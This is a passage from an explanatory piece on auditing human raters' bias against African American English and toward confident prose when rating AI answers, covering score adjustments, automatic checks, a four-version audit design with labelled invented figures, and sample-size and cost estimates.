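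Matched answers can help avoid this problem. Suppose the formula puts standard answers ahead by 0.50 in ordinary votes. In a separate test with identical content, raters choose the standard version 57% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.28, as in the earlier training example. Developers should subtract only 0.28, because the other 0.22 may reflect better answers.

Subtracting a constant also can't restore information that raters never provided. If raters miss errors in confident answers, the adjustment can lower the score of every confident answer by the same amount, but it can't identify which ones contain errors.

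### Checking answers by test or proof

Some answers can be checked for correctness without a rater's opinion. A program can compare a number with the known solution or run code on test cases, and proof assistant software can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. None of these checks depends on whether the explanation is in AAE, slang or textbook English.

Testing the output directly is the most reliable protection against both under-rating and over-rating, but it covers only what the test measures. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody included. A correct final number doesn't prove that the explanation is right. Someone must translate a proof in ordinary language into the proof assistant's language before it can be checked, and may repair a gap in the proof without noticing.

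Most of the cost of automatic checks comes from writing good tests, which developers can then reuse. Advice, summaries and letters seldom have one checkable answer, although raters can still verify individual facts in them. Developers could use automatic checks wherever possible and spend the savings on better raters for the rest.

### An audit with four versions of each answer

Before choosing a method, a developer needs to know what kind of bias its raters have. An audit could start with questions that have known answers. For each question, writers would prepare a correct answer and one with a single realistic error, each in both standard English and AAE. AAE speakers should write the dialect versions, and other speakers should check that each pair makes the same claims with the same confidence.

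Four groups of raters would each see every question once, with one of four kinds of answer. The kinds would rotate across questions so that each group sees all four. This design makes it harder for raters to guess the study's purpose and deliberately treat the two registers alike. Raters would decide whether each answer is correct, then give it an overall score.

The invented figures below show how often raters might accept an answer as correct. The last column is the acceptance rate for correct dialect answers minus the rate for incorrect ones. In standard English, raters accept 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, a difference of 50 points.

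| What happens with dialect | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| General penalty | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Less ability to spot errors | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Over-correction | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

Raters who apply a general penalty to dialect answers accept fewer of them, whether correct or incorrect, but still distinguish right from wrong as well as before. For these raters, a warning or a statistical adjustment might be enough. Raters who lose the ability to spot errors in dialect reject more correct answers and accept more incorrect ones. Their average acceptance stays at 55%, so an audit of the average alone would not reveal any bias. These raters need help understanding the dialect, or someone else should check the answers.

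A warning about bias might make raters over-correct. They would then accept more wrong answers in dialect as well as more correct ones, and a developer who checked only the correct answers could mistake this for an improvement.

The same design can measure over-rating if the second register is confident or ornate prose. If raters accept 85% of correct answers and 55% of incorrect ones in a confident version, they are both too generous and worse at spotting errors.

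To test a remedy, the developer would give the warning or the new rating guide to a random half of the raters in each group. The remedy works if it brings the dialect figures closer to the standard ones without making raters worse at judging either register.

### How many ratings does an audit need?

Suppose the developer also shows raters two versions of the same correct answer and asks which is better. With no bias, they would choose the standard version 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 57%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of comparisons must be about

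((1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.57 × 0.43)) / (0.57 − 0.50))² ≈ 400

A smaller preference takes far more. Detecting 52.4%, the figure in Juzek and Ward's experiment on overused words, would take about 3,400 comparisons.

These numbers assume that every comparison is independent, as if each came from a different rater and a different answer. In practice raters judge many answers, and someone who dislikes dialect will tend to dislike it every time. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of comparisons by

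1 + (comparisons per rater − 1) × correlation between one rater's choices

If each rater makes 20 comparisons and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the audit needs about 1,160 comparisons from 58 raters. If each rater makes five, the audit needs only about 560 comparisons, but it needs 112 raters.

The four-version audit needs more data to detect a loss of ability than to detect a general penalty. With acceptance rates like those in the table, detecting a 10-point general penalty takes roughly 600 independent ratings, while detecting a 10-point fall in the difference between acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers takes about 2,500. A smaller audit could easily miss the loss of ability, which is the more harmful problem.

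Using more raters doesn't make up for using too few answers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 responses from 19 AI models to texts in standard English and AAE, but it used only 35 pairs of texts. Its main test therefore averaged the responses to each text before comparing the pairs. An audit of human raters should do the same, because otherwise one clumsy translation can count hundreds of times.

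The ratings needn't be expensive. Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes per comparison, and the annotators for *Inside the Unfair Judge* earned $15 an hour. At those rates, 1,160 comparisons would take about 39 hours and cost about $580. Writing and checking a few hundred matched answers would probably cost more than the ratings.
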